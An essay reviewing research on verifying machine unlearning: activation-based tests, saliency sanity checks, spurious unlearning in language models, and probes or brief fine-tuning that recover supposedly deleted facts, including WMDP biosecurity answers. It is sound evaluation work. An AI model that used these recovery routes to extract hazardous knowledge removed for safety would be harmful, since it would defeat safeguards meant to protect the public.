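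Explanations also change during ordinary training. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) measures explanation drift, the change in a text classifier's word attributions from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next. Its stabilisation point is the first epoch at which drift becomes small and stays small. That epoch often came before validation accuracy peaked, and some drift continued afterwards. The extra training in the harbour methods presumably caused some drift of this kind.

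### When nobody can afford to retrain

In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) retrained a small image classifier, ResNet18 on the dataset CIFAR10, in about 20 minutes, while four approximate methods took between 85 and 252 seconds. A developer with a model of that size has little excuse for omitting the retrained reference. For the largest models, retraining even one copy may be impractical, let alone nineteen.

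SISA retrains only the affected sub-models, but it saved little time in the same experiments. Removing a tenth of the training images took 1,160 seconds, compared with 1,172 for full retraining, presumably because the deleted images were spread over all five shards. SISA would save much more time on a request to delete only a few images, provided the developer had chosen it before training began.

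Data that the model never saw can sometimes stand in for the reference, because a retrained model should treat a deleted photograph like any other new photograph. Consistent with this, a model that Zhou and colleagues retrained without a random tenth of CIFAR10 correctly classified 92.5 per cent of the deleted images and 92.4 per cent of the test images. On CIFAR100 the figures were 74.9 and 76.1 per cent. A developer can therefore check whether the unlearned model's explanations of deleted items differ systematically from its explanations of similar unseen items. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal explanations, but a small retrained model could test whether the substitution is sound. The substitution fails when a whole class is deleted. A retrained model that has never seen a ship classifies almost no ships correctly, so unseen images from other classes don't show how it should treat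 ships.

Almost anyone who can run the unlearning method can also use two other baselines. One is a control update with the same number of training steps and no target to remove, which shows how much drift to expect. The other is the matched retained inputs. With these, a developer can show that the explanation changed mainly where it was supposed to, but not what the new explanation should be.

### Comparing activations without a retrained model

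Zhou and colleagues propose a test built on exactly these materials, Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV). It took 4.4 seconds on the classifier that took 20 minutes to retrain. RUV compares internal activations rather than heatmaps or answers, since a provider can change a model's answers without changing much inside it. The verifier runs the original and unlearned models on the forget set, on an equal number of retained images and on a reference set of up to 10,000 images. Four measures then describe what happened to each image:

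- Activation Route Shift is the change in which units are active. RUV compares the set of units above zero in the two models, and also the set of the 10 per cent with the largest magnitudes.
- Representation Shift is one minus the cosine similarity between the image's activation vectors in the two models.
- Neighbourhood Persistence Gap is the turnover among the image's ten nearest reference images.
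- Manifold Rank Drop shows whether the image has become isolated from its own class. RUV takes its similarity to the nearest reference image with a compatible label, ranks that against the same figure for the reference images, and records how far the rank fell.

For a whole class, RUV reads the activations that enter the final classifier. For individual images it averages over the earlier blocks of the network. The decision then has four steps:

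1. For each measure, subtract the average for the retained images from the average for the forget set. This is the gap, G.
2. Shuffle the "forget" and "retained" tags 1,000 times and recompute G each time, to learn what gaps arise by chance.
3. Standardise the real gap: Z = (G − mean of shuffled gaps) / standard deviation of shuffled gaps.
4. Take the second-largest of the four Z values and accept the unlearning claim if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the second-largest values from the shuffles.

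The second-largest value can exceed a threshold only if at least two of the four measures do, so a single outlier cannot decide the result. The rule does not require all four to respond, because different unlearning methods disturb a network in different ways. In a smaller comparison on 100 requests of each kind, this rule had an accuracy of 99.1 per cent for class requests and 95.7 per cent for sample requests. Requiring all four measures to respond gave 91.9 and 86.4 per cent. Without the retained images, accuracy fell to 84.2 per cent for class requests and, more sharply, to 77.4 per cent for sample requests.

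The main experiments used CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and FaceScrub, a dataset of faces. Each request removed either one class (one person in FaceScrub) or a sample of 10 per cent of the training images. RUV's mean accuracy across retraining, SISA and four approximate methods was 98.9 per cent for class requests and 94.9 per cent for sample requests.

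These percentages show how often RUV accepted a model after the researchers had run an unlearning method on it, regardless of whether any information remained. After SSD, an approximate method, a CIFAR10 model still recognised 12.8 per cent of images from the forgotten class, compared with 1.5 per cent after retraining. RUV accepted 98.4 per cent of the SSD models for that dataset, and each acceptance counted as correct. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues removed only part of the requested data but audited the whole request. When they removed three quarters of the data, RUV accepted 84 per cent of the class requests and 65 per cent of the sample requests.

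RUV detects change specific to the target, which need not be forgetting. Zhou and colleagues tested for this by training the original model for ten more epochs on the forget set with the correct labels, which reinforces the knowledge. RUV rejected 96.8 per cent of these models for class requests and 92.9 per cent for sample requests. These results support RUV, but the control was probably easy, because the original CIFAR10 models already classified about 99 per cent of those images correctly and further training had little left to change. Three of the four measures also ignore the direction of a change, and passing two is enough for acceptance. If an update moved all of one person's photographs together to a new region of the activation space, different units would become active and the vectors would point elsewhere, yet a probe might find that person as easily as before.

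These experiments also lack seed variation, because the retrained models started from the original model's initial weights. Two networks with different initial weights can learn the same feature in different units, so a unit-by-unit comparison would show large shifts for every image, forgotten or retained, and these might hide the effect of the deletion. Small requests are also difficult. Accuracy was 80.6 per cent when the request covered 1 per cent of CIFAR10's training images, or 500 pictures, and the dock worker who wants a few clips removed is asking for far less.

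One set of results does not fit the published definitions. Zhou and colleagues also submitted models in which they had altered only the final answers and left the internal layers unchanged, so these models serve as an unchanged-weights control for RUV. Identical activations give zero on all four measures for every image, so the threshold should be zero and RUV should reject every such model with a margin of zero. The reported rejection rates are between 99.0 and 99.9 per cent, with average margins between −1.19 and −1.05. A threshold that far above zero requires scores that vary from image to image, which identical activations can't produce. Nearly all the verdicts are correct, but the code seems to involve some randomness that the definitions omit. RUV also assumes that the activations the verifier receives come from the submitted model.

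### Running the explainer again

The remaining checks need only one model. The simplest is to run the explainer several times on the same input with different random seeds and measure the spread. LIME's scores, for example, vary because it samples at random. If the spread is as large as the difference between the original and unlearned models' explanations, that difference can't be interpreted. Taking more samples or averaging over runs reduces the spread, while fixing the random seed only hides it.

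A deterministic explainer such as SIDU or LRP passes automatically, even if its explanations are wrong. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) proposes a test of the spread itself. A developer replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checks that the uncertainty of the explanations rises as the model's knowledge disappears. If the uncertainty stays level, the estimate has little to do with what the model learned.

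### Agreement between explainers

A developer can also run two or more explainers on the same model and compare the features they rank highest. The explainers often disagree. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) cites a practitioner study in which 84 per cent of users had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

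Two explainers can disagree without either being wrong. For example, at x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 1, the function f = x₁ + 10x₂ has gradient (1, 10), which ranks x₂ first because a small change in x₂ affects f more than an equal change in x₁. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives (100, 10), which ranks x₁ first because x₁ contributes 100 of the total 110. The developer has to decide whether the unlearning claim is about sensitivity to small changes or contribution to the total.

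Elangovan and Ting trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five categories, first with most of each network frozen and then with more layers free to change. For each image, they compared the heatmaps from before and after the second stage by dividing the area highlighted in both by the area highlighted in either. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, so corrected mistakes could not explain any changes in the heatmaps.

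| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3's explanations look the most stable with one explainer and DenseNet201's with the other. ResNet50V2 comes last with both, so the reversal is less complete than Elangovan and Ting suggest, and their spreads measure variation across images rather than across repeated training runs. The choice of explainer can still have a severe effect within one disease. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. An operator who wanted to show that unlearning had transformed the model, or that it had left retained images alone, could pick whichever explainer supported that claim. Elangovan and Ting want regulatory submissions to name the explainer for this reason. It would help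 more if the operator had to name it before running the comparison.

Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence when the methods are related. Guided GradCAM is the product of Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, so its heatmaps are almost bound to resemble theirs. For some common networks, LRP and DeepLift reduce to multiplying the gradient by the input, so matching heatmaps from LRP, DeepLift and gradient-times-input should count as a single piece of evidence.

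### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced a way to detect explainers whose output doesn't depend on the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the top down, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. In a second test, they retrained the network on shuffled labels, so that it memorised the training set and learned nothing general. An explainer that depends on what the model learned should produce a different heatmap in both tests.

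Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM gave almost the same picture however much of the network the researchers had destroyed. Their heatmaps looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using a model. An explainer like this is useless for verifying unlearning, because its heatmaps would hardly change whether the operator had removed everything or nothing.

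With methods that multiply by the input, a reader could still make out the bird in the heatmap after several blocks of an ImageNet network had been given random weights. The sizes of the scores still correlated with the original ones, but their signs became unrelated almost at once. The bird stays visible because the score for pixel i is xᵢgᵢ, where xᵢ is the pixel's value and gᵢ is the gradient. A black pixel therefore scores zero whatever the gradient is, and bright pixels tend to score highly even when gᵢ is random. In thermal footage, a pedestrian is a bright shape on a dark quay, so a method of this kind could still highlight her after flawless unlearning.

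Newer explainers can fail too. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), heatmaps from a method called SplitLRP still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of an image network were randomised. The paper attributes this to exploding gradients in the method's calculation, and uses the check only as a complement because earlier researchers had found shortcomings in the top-down version. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests from classifiers to networks that locate objects, which are closer to the harbour system.

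*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls these checks necessary but not sufficient. An explainer could respond to randomisation, which wipes out everything the model knows, but miss an unlearning update that changes the weights only slightly. A developer could partly address this by adding random noise to the weights, with the same overall size as the unlearning update, and checking whether the explainer responds.

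The opposite failure is an explanation that changes when the model's behaviour doesn't. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a shift-invariance test that detects this. For a model f(x) = w·x, adding a constant vector c to every input and subtracting w·c inside the model leaves every output unchanged. The gradient is still w, but gradient times input changes from wᵢxᵢ to wᵢ(xᵢ + cᵢ) for each feature i. The effect of an ordinary change in how a camera records brightness, with a matching correction in the model, could therefore be mistaken for an effect of unlearning.

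### Removing the highest-ranked features

Anyone with query access can test a heatmap by covering the pixels it ranks highest. If this changes the output no more than covering random pixels, the ranking is wrong. The deletion curve plots the output as the tester removes pixels, starting with the highest-ranked. The insertion curve starts from a blurred image and plots the output as the tester restores pixels in the same order. It should rise quickly if the explanation is faithful.

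At the harbour, the operator could paint a van out of an image and check that the count drops by one, then paint out a pedestrian and check that the count stays the same. This tests the claim about what changed more directly than any heatmap does.

A pass is doubtful because an image with a hole in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the hole itself may change the output. The ROAR (remove and retrain) benchmark addresses this by retraining the model on images with the top features missing. Elangovan and Ting report that many popular explainers did no better on it than random rankings. But retraining produces a different model from the one being audited, so ROAR is better suited to choosing an explainer in advance than to checking a particular unlearned model.

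Deletion curves are also less informative for the forgotten class on the forget set. After Zhou and colleagues retrained a CIFAR10 model without one class, its average confidence in that class on the forgotten images was about 5 per cent, which can't fall much further whichever pixels the tester covers. The curve is more informative for the class the model now predicts for those images, or on retained inputs.

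### Why a consistent explanation can be wrong

An edge detector would do very well on most of these tests. It gives the same output for an image every time, and that output closely resembles Guided Backpropagation's. Because the output does not depend on the model, the distances between explanations are all zero, whether the comparison is original to unlearned, unlearned to retrained, or retrained to retrained. A reader who looked only at the distance between the unlearned and retrained models would conclude that unlearning had been perfect. Randomising the weights exposes the fault, as does the zero distance between the original and retrained models.

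Randomisation also misses some errors that come from what the explainer can express. Loncour and colleagues replaced "James" in their sentences with a random word, so that one class contained "John" and the other was defined by the absence of "John". The models still learned the task perfectly. LRP can only score words that are present, so for the second class it could not show the reason for the prediction. The explanations from different models still broadly agreed, with an average correlation of about 0.7 between each model's explanations and the mean of the others'. Random explanations would have had a correlation near zero. The highest scores tended to go to words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word.

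## How can an explanation look clean while the deleted knowledge remains?

LRP failed to show that the absence of "John" decided a prediction because of a limit in the explainer. Even an entirely accurate attribution can mislead a reader who takes it as evidence of removal, because it describes only what the model uses to produce a particular output. The model may still contain information it no longer uses for that output. This can happen when an honest developer runs a standard unlearning method and publishes a faithful heatmap.

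### The model switches to an equivalent input

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example, and an update changes a model's formula from 2·x₁ to 2·x₂. The gradient with respect to x₁ falls from 2 to 0, so the attribution for x₁ disappears, while every prediction stays the same. If a regulator had ordered the developer to stop using x₁, the new attributions would correctly show that the model no longer uses it. But the model still applies everything it learned from x₁, because x₂ contains the same information.

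Any weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 2 give the same predictions, so the attribution for x₁ could take any value. That value depends on the random starting weights. Because the inputs are equal, gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. A model that starts with weights of 0.3 and −0.1 ends with 1.2 and 0.8, and one that starts with those weights swapped ends with 0.8 and 1.2. Two models trained on the same data can therefore make identical predictions but give x₁ different attributions.

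Real inputs are rarely identical, but they often carry some of the same information. One of the methods in *Boundary Unlearning* moved a model's attention from people's faces to the background. If every photograph of one person came from the same press conference, the background could identify her as well as her face. A heatmap with no colour on her face would look the same whether the model could no longer identify her or now identified her by the background.

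The developer can check for this by making examples in which the two inputs differ. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the old model predicts 2 and the new one predicts 0. With the values reversed, the new model predicts 2, which shows that the knowledge moved to x₂. For the photographs, the developer could paste other people's faces onto the press-conference background. The developer can also check where the attribution moved. A measure of attribution on the target alone, such as coverage of people in the harbour study, cannot reveal a substitution.

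### The same answer in different words

A language model can also make a substitution in its output. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and many unlearning methods lower the probability of the exact sentences in the forget set. The simplest, gradient ascent, trains the model to increase its error on those sentences. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler version that makes smaller updates for sentences that are already unlikely.

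*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. One question asked in which language a certain author usually writes, and the original model answered "English" in a full sentence. After NPO, the probability of that sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording, fell from 1.00 to 0.20. The model still replied that she writes mainly in English, even though these scores suggested it had forgotten the answer. The paper calls this spurious unlearning.

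They say this happens because probabilities must add up to one. Suppose the original model gives the target sentence a probability of 0.90, a paraphrase 0.06 and an unrelated answer 0.04. If training lowers the target to 0.06 and leaves the scores of the other two unchanged, they share the remaining 0.94 in the old ratio of 6 to 4. The paraphrase rises to 0.56 and becomes the most likely answer. In the experiments, gradient ascent and NPO both at first raised the probability of the original model's most likely alternative answers. The effect lasted under NPO, but under gradient ascent it later disappeared as the model's language broke down.

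Standard measures can give an unlearned model the same forgetting score as a retrained reference even when their answers differ. On Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters and a forget set of 10 per cent, NPO and the retrained reference both scored 0.58 on a combination of four measures. But when another language model judged the meaning of the answers, NPO's were considerably closer to the original model's than the retrained reference's were.

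Li and colleagues propose penalising the model's own most confident answers along with the target sentences. The better of their two versions had a forgetting score of 0.59, almost the same as NPO's, but the judge rated its answers as less similar to the originals, an improvement that the score mostly did not measure.

An attribution has the same weakness, because it explains one chosen output. A developer who compares attributions for the original sentence is explaining something the unlearned model almost never writes. The developer should also read the answer the model now gives, check whether it contains the deleted fact, and then explain that answer.

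### The prompt no longer brings up the answer

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, developed an attribution method for this purpose, called UNPACT. It removes one token at a time from the prompt and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. The contribution of token xᵢ in prompt x to answer y is

C(xᵢ, y) = LP(x, y) − LP(x without xᵢ, y),

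where LP is the log probability of the answer, averaged over its tokens. If removing a word lowers the typical probability of each answer token from 0.5 to 0.05, the word's contribution is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. A negative contribution means that the word made the answer less likely.

A prompt's key tokens are those with the largest positive contributions. Zhang and colleagues compared the key tokens before and after unlearning, and counted the model's focus as intact if the two sets had a cosine similarity above 0.5. For example, if the key tokens were "Harry" and "Potter" before unlearning and only "Harry" after, the similarity is 0.71, so the focus counts as intact.

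They tested six unlearning methods. Four combined gradient ascent or NPO with one of two ways of protecting the model's other knowledge. The fifth, task vector, overtrains a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. The sixth, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), pushes the activations for the forget set in a random direction. The models were Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. The three benchmarks covered BBC news articles, the Harry Potter books, and the biosecurity part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge.

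Focus stayed intact more often when the model still answered correctly. On News, it was intact for 69.6 per cent of the answers that survived unlearning and 35.4 per cent of those that did not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus on key words. A developer needs to infer in the other direction, from a changed attribution to a lost answer, and these figures support that inference only weakly. The last column gives the probability that an answer was lost given that its focus was lost, assuming that half of all answers were lost.

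| Benchmark | Focus lost, among lost answers | Focus lost, among surviving answers | Ratio | Probability that the answer was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 64.6% | 30.4% | 2.1 | 68% |
| Books | 71.8% | 50.4% | 1.4 | 59% |
| WMDP | 82.0% | 75.7% | 1.1 | 52% |

On News, lost focus is modest evidence that the model no longer gives the answer. On WMDP it is almost no evidence, because the focus also changed for three quarters of the answers the model still gives. These are averages over the six methods, which vary widely. On News, the ratio is 4.0 for one version of NPO and 1.3 for RMU.

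The true ratios may be lower still. Zhang and colleagues searched for the key-token thresholds that best separated correct answers from incorrect ones. They also calculated the key tokens for whatever answer the model gave. When an answer is lost, the comparison is therefore between words that supported the old answer and words that support a different one, which would probably differ even if the model had not changed. Scoring the original answer in both models, alongside the new one, would separate the effect of the changed answer from the effect of the changed model.

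An unlearned model can also lose focus on a question's key words and still retain the association. Zhang and colleagues took questions that the original model had answered correctly and the unlearned model had not, and added a short instruction to concentrate on certain words in the question, chosen from the original model's key tokens. They did not change the weights and always took the model's most likely answer. On average, this recovered 51.2 per cent of the supposedly forgotten answers on News, 30.7 per cent on Books and 54.4 per cent on WMDP. Drawing many random answers to the unaltered question recovered 33.8, 15.3 and 31.3 per cent.

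Some of those recoveries are probably guesses. The researchers tried different subsets of the key tokens, and even three key tokens give seven subsets to try. WMDP questions have four options, so three independent guesses would include the right one 58 per cent of the time, more than the reported 54.4 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, so this calculation doesn't explain the result, but it shows why the WMDP figure needs a baseline. RMU's results also suggest guessing, because its recovery rate was 63.4 per cent on WMDP but only 9.5 per cent on News and 14.3 per cent on Books, where a guess seldom succeeds.

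The News result is harder to dismiss because its answers are names, dates and amounts. But Zhang and colleagues did not run the procedure on a model that had never learned the articles, so the result does not show how many answers come from guessing or from clues in the question.

The cleanest attributions came from models that unlearning had ruined. When Zhang and colleagues trained for longer than recommended, some models produced nonsense that didn't depend on any word in the prompt, so their attributions showed no dependence on the target either. Automatic metrics can be misleading in the same way. In one example from Li and colleagues, a model that only repeated the word "always" received perfect forgetting scores. Attributions on retained questions would expose this failure.

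### The output layer ignores what the activations contain

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can have the answer in its activations and never give it. A language model converts its context C (the question plus any words it has already written) into a vector of activations R. Its last layer then computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, V = W·R + b. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the model draws the next token Z from them. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 50 to every score does not change the probabilities.

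Suppose moving the activations in a direction q adds the same amount, λ, to every score. For example, take a vocabulary of three tokens and let the rows of W be (1, 5), (−1, 5) and (0, 5). The activations (0.4, 7) and (0.4, −3) then produce scores that differ by 50 for every token, so the probabilities are identical. If the second coordinate encoded a person's birthplace, anyone who read the activations could learn it, even though this layer's output probabilities wouldn't reveal it.

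Theorem 1 in the paper extends this to directions that the output layer almost ignores. A direction q is ε-insensitive if W·q = λ·1 + u, where 1 is a vector of ones and no entry of u is larger than ε in size. S is the sensitive content of the answer, μ_S is the average position along q for each value of S, and τ² is the variance of random noise around that average. Mutual information, I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The theorem gives two bounds:

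- In the activations: I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)
- At the output: I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

N is the entropy power, a measure of how spread out μ_S is. The output layer W does not appear in the lower bound. Training that changes only W can therefore reduce both ε and the information at the output to zero, while the activations keep as much information as before.

The theorem's assumptions do not fit an ordinary network exactly. They require noise in the activations that is independent of the context, but the paper also defines R as a fixed function of the context, which rules out such noise. The output bound is also an odd measure of leakage. If each question has only one right answer, the question determines S, so I(S; Z | C) is zero even for a model that answers openly. The argument about explanations needs only the cancellation in the three-token example, which does not depend on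 these assumptions.

Let a(x) be the position of the activations along q for input x, and let pᵢ be the probability of token i. By the chain rule, a(x) contributes this much to the gradient of pᵢ:

(Σⱼ ∂pᵢ/∂Vⱼ) · λ · ∇a(x).

For softmax, the sum in brackets is pᵢ − pᵢ·Σⱼpⱼ. This is zero because the probabilities add up to one, so the contribution is zero however strongly a(x) depends on the input. If the output layer is only ε-insensitive, the contribution is at most ε/2 times the size of ∇a(x). Removing words and watching the output, as UNPACT does, fails for the same reason. An attribution for a token's raw score could still include λ·∇a(x), but this term is the same for every token and doesn't indicate which answer the model has stored.

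The harbour counter with b = 0 is the simplest case. Its last layer ignores the unit that responds to people, so the unit has no effect on the output, and even a better explainer of the output would not reveal it.

Work on ordinary fine-tuning suggests why training tends to produce models like this. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several interchangeable expansions. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only half of these expansions. The models soon stopped generating the other half, but their activations still represented those expansions as equivalent to the kept ones. This changed only after orders of magnitude more training.

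During that long interval, the models also used the deleted expansions to interpret text, although they no longer wrote them. When one appeared in the context, the models predicted the continuation almost as well as theoretically possible. A developer who ran attributions only on generated text would miss this remaining knowledge, but inputs that contain the deleted material could reveal it.

Luo and colleagues attribute the early suppression to the difference between the old and new next-token distributions, which the model can correct with little change to its internal features. They attribute the later loss of the representation to random drift in the weights. The time to suppression was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time to loss of the representation was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. They found a similar delay in a model trained on two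 languages and fine-tuned on one. The experiments did not use unlearning methods, and the training did not penalise the deleted rules, so the timing may differ when a method targets the activations directly.

### What a probe finds and what it learns

If the output can't show what the activations contain, the developer has to examine the activations. Reisizadeh and colleagues did this by training a new output layer for each layer of an unlearned model. They kept the model fixed, trained each new output layer on 80 per cent of the questions and answers in the forget set, and tested it on the remaining 20 per cent. They call these output layers generative probes because they produce full answers. Earlier work on WMDP used linear probes that only chose between the options of a multiple-choice question.

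They ran the probes on three benchmarks:

- TOFU, with 400 questions about 20 invented authors, on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct
- MUSE-News, with facts and verbatim passages from news articles, on Llama-2-7B
- the biosecurity part of WMDP, with the multiple-choice questions rewritten as open ones, on Zephyr-7B-beta.

On TOFU, the probes recovered more from the hidden layers of almost every unlearned model than appeared in its answers. On MUSE-News, they recovered substantial verbatim text from several layers of models whose output reproduced almost none. For example, when asked for the year of a party, the models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO (a simplified NPO) and SAM (NPO with added protection against recovery) answered 2004, 2000 and 2001, but the probes at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005, for all three.

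On WMDP, RMU seemed to remove the most knowledge when models were tested with multiple-choice questions, but it leaked more than SimNPO or NPO under generative probes. Multiple-choice accuracy was 31.2 per cent after RMU, 41.6 after SimNPO and 42.5 after NPO, where guessing would give 25. A model can fail to pick the right answer from four options even when a probe can generate that answer from its activations.

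But a trained probe may itself have learned the answer. The probes of Reisizadeh and colleagues are described as lightweight, yet each has a weight for every pairing of a vocabulary token with an activation, or more than 100 million weights for each of the three models. Testing on held-out questions stops a probe from memorising the tested answers, but it can still learn about the people in them. TOFU has 20 questions for each author, so a random split would put about 16 of them in the probe's training data. A probe that learns an author's birthplace and genre from those could make a good guess at the other four.

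Running the same probe on a retrained reference would show whether the probe is recovering deleted knowledge. The reference has never seen the forget set, so anything the probe recovers from it must come from the probe's own training, clues in the question or general knowledge. Only what it recovers from the unlearned model beyond this would count as residual knowledge, which is information from the forget set that someone can still recover. Reisizadeh and colleagues compared their probes with each model's output and with probes on the original model, but not with probes on a retrained reference. For TOFU, such a reference requires only fine-tuning a small model on the retain set, and Li and colleagues report results for one with the same size and forget set.

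Running the same probe on the retrained reference as a control could change the conclusion. Suppose a probe recovers 50 per cent of the answers from an unlearned model that gives none of them in its output. If it also recovers 40 per cent from the retrained reference, only the 10-point difference is evidence of residual knowledge.

When no retrained reference is available, controls that take less compute can rule out particular explanations. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how language models learn to use their activations, describes probes trained on shuffled labels, on the words of the prompt alone, on random numbers of the same shape as the activations, and on the model before any training. If a probe does as well with the prompt's words as with the activations, the activations have added nothing. These controls measure what a probe can learn without drawing on the model's knowledge,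 but they don't show what a model trained without the forget set would contain.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that a successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. This matters a great deal to a developer who wants to know whether the model will act on the knowledge, though it may not matter to a person who wants her data erased. The grammar experiments are more informative for the developer because they showed that the deleted rules still helped with prediction.

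### Who can reach what remains

A model may contain knowledge that the people who use it can't get out. An ordinary user can ask a question, reword it or ask it again. Someone with more skill and time can work out which words to stress. Probing and further training require the weights, and the published versions of both also used part of the forget set. Reisizadeh and colleagues' results on MUSE-News allow a rough comparison. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained data, SURE is another published method, and PARS is the researchers' own. All scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more leakage.

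| Method | Facts, one answer | Leakage within 64 answers | Facts after retraining on some forgotten text | Verbatim text, before → after that retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 96.4 | – | 56.3 |
| GradDiff | 53.4 | 93.2 | 57.1 | 22.5 → 73.2 |
| NPO | 41.3 | 90.9 | 50.1 | 0.3 → 41.5 |
| SimNPO | 47.1 | 92.0 | 52.7 | 13.9 → 78.9 |
| SURE | 38.7 | 88.7 | 49.5 | 0.0 → 39.5 |
| SAM | 42.3 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 0.0 → 41.3 |
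| PARS | 40.1 | 80.6 | 45.3 | 0.9 → 26.8 |

NPO almost eliminated verbatim reproduction of passages, but the model kept about two thirds of its original score for facts. When the researchers drew 64 random answers to each question instead of one, its leakage score was 90.9, close to the original model's 96.4. A user can do the same by asking a question repeatedly. Some answers will be right by luck, especially for questions about a year or a percentage, and again only a retrained reference would show how many. Still, these models are far from the theorem's extreme case, in which the output reveals nothing, and repeated questioning may recover much of what the probes found.

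The last two columns come from relearning, in which the researchers fine-tuned each unlearned model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. NPO's verbatim recall rose from 0.3 to 41.5. This rise may partly reflect hidden knowledge returning, but the fine-tuning also teaches the model the text again. GradDiff and SimNPO finished at 73.2 and 78.9, well above the original model's 56.3, so at least part of their recall must be new learning.

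In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) tested whether image classifiers that had unlearned one class still retained knowledge of it. They fine-tuned the models on five examples of the class and counted the epochs until each recognised 90 per cent of new images from it. Seven of ten models retrained without the class also reached 90 per cent, after 44 to 48 epochs, so relearning alone doesn't show that knowledge remained. Models unlearned with SSD relearned the class faster, in 25 to 35 epochs, which is the evidence of residual knowledge. They also kept more of their accuracy on other classes.

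Comparing activations alone would have been a less reliable test. Yong and colleagues compared them using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities between images in two models and so works even if the same feature sits in different units. On the forgotten class, retrained models had an average CKA of 0.800 with one another. The original model's CKA with them was 0.580 and SSD's was 0.603, so SSD had hardly moved the activations towards those of the retrained models, even though it cut accuracy on the class from 98.65 per cent to zero. Another method, Amnesiac, had a CKA of only 0.087, yet none of its three models relearned the class in the time allowed. A model whose activations differ from those of retrained models is not equivalent to them, but the deleted class may still be impossible to recover.

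A head start in relearning can also be real but small. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), speech models were trained on one language and then switched to another. They later relearned the first in 13 to 14 per cent fewer steps than models never exposed to it needed to learn it. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed what the earliest layers had kept. Such an advantage shows that the earlier training left a trace, but it would save an attacker very little work.

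PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression) is designed to remove what probes can find. During unlearning, it trains probes on several layers to reproduce the forget set, and trains the model to make those probes fail. On MUSE-News it resisted relearning best, with verbatim recall of 26.8 compared with 41.3 for SAM. That is a reduction of 35 per cent, and its score for facts was 10 per cent lower, but the paper's text gives these reductions as 61 and 19 per cent. The introduction also reports perfect forgetting on TOFU and an 82.7 per cent reduction in leakage over 64 answers, but the results table gives leakage scores of 73.7 for PARS and 84.3 for the original model, a reduction of 13 per cent. After relearning on TOFU, PARS and plain NPO both scored 20.4.

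PARS therefore appears to be a moderate improvement on one benchmark. Its success against probes is weaker evidence than its resistance to relearning, because its training used probes of the same general kind, and a different probe might still succeed. Its membership inference score on TOFU was −104.6, compared with −1.8 for the original model and between −3.1 and −6.3 for the other methods. Reisizadeh and colleagues count a lower score as better forgetting, but a model that had never seen the data would be unlikely to assign it such low probability, and a score that extreme could reveal which texts the developer had tried to remove.

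How hard the deleted knowledge must be to recover depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can restrict users to prompts and limit repeated questions, so they can't use probes or relearning. If it publishes the weights, anyone who has a few of the deleted texts can run 75 steps of training.

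## Can a language model report truthfully what it has forgotten or how it was changed?

Chat users can ask a language model what information it has, and its self-report is often the only explanation they get. *Confess What You Know* (2026) gives an example of how much these self-reports vary. The original model had learned that an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, belongs to the LGBTQ+ community. When asked about her, some unlearned models still gave that answer in slightly different words, one made up a different attribute, and one expressed uncertainty. The model that the paper treats as its gold standard produced meaningless repetition. A model can express uncertainty about a fact it still has, though most readers would take the uncertain answer as the honest one.

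### What would make "I don't know" true

A model's statement that it has forgotten something is true if the model can't produce the answer when asked in another way. The statement is useful as evidence only if the model also makes it because the answer is missing.

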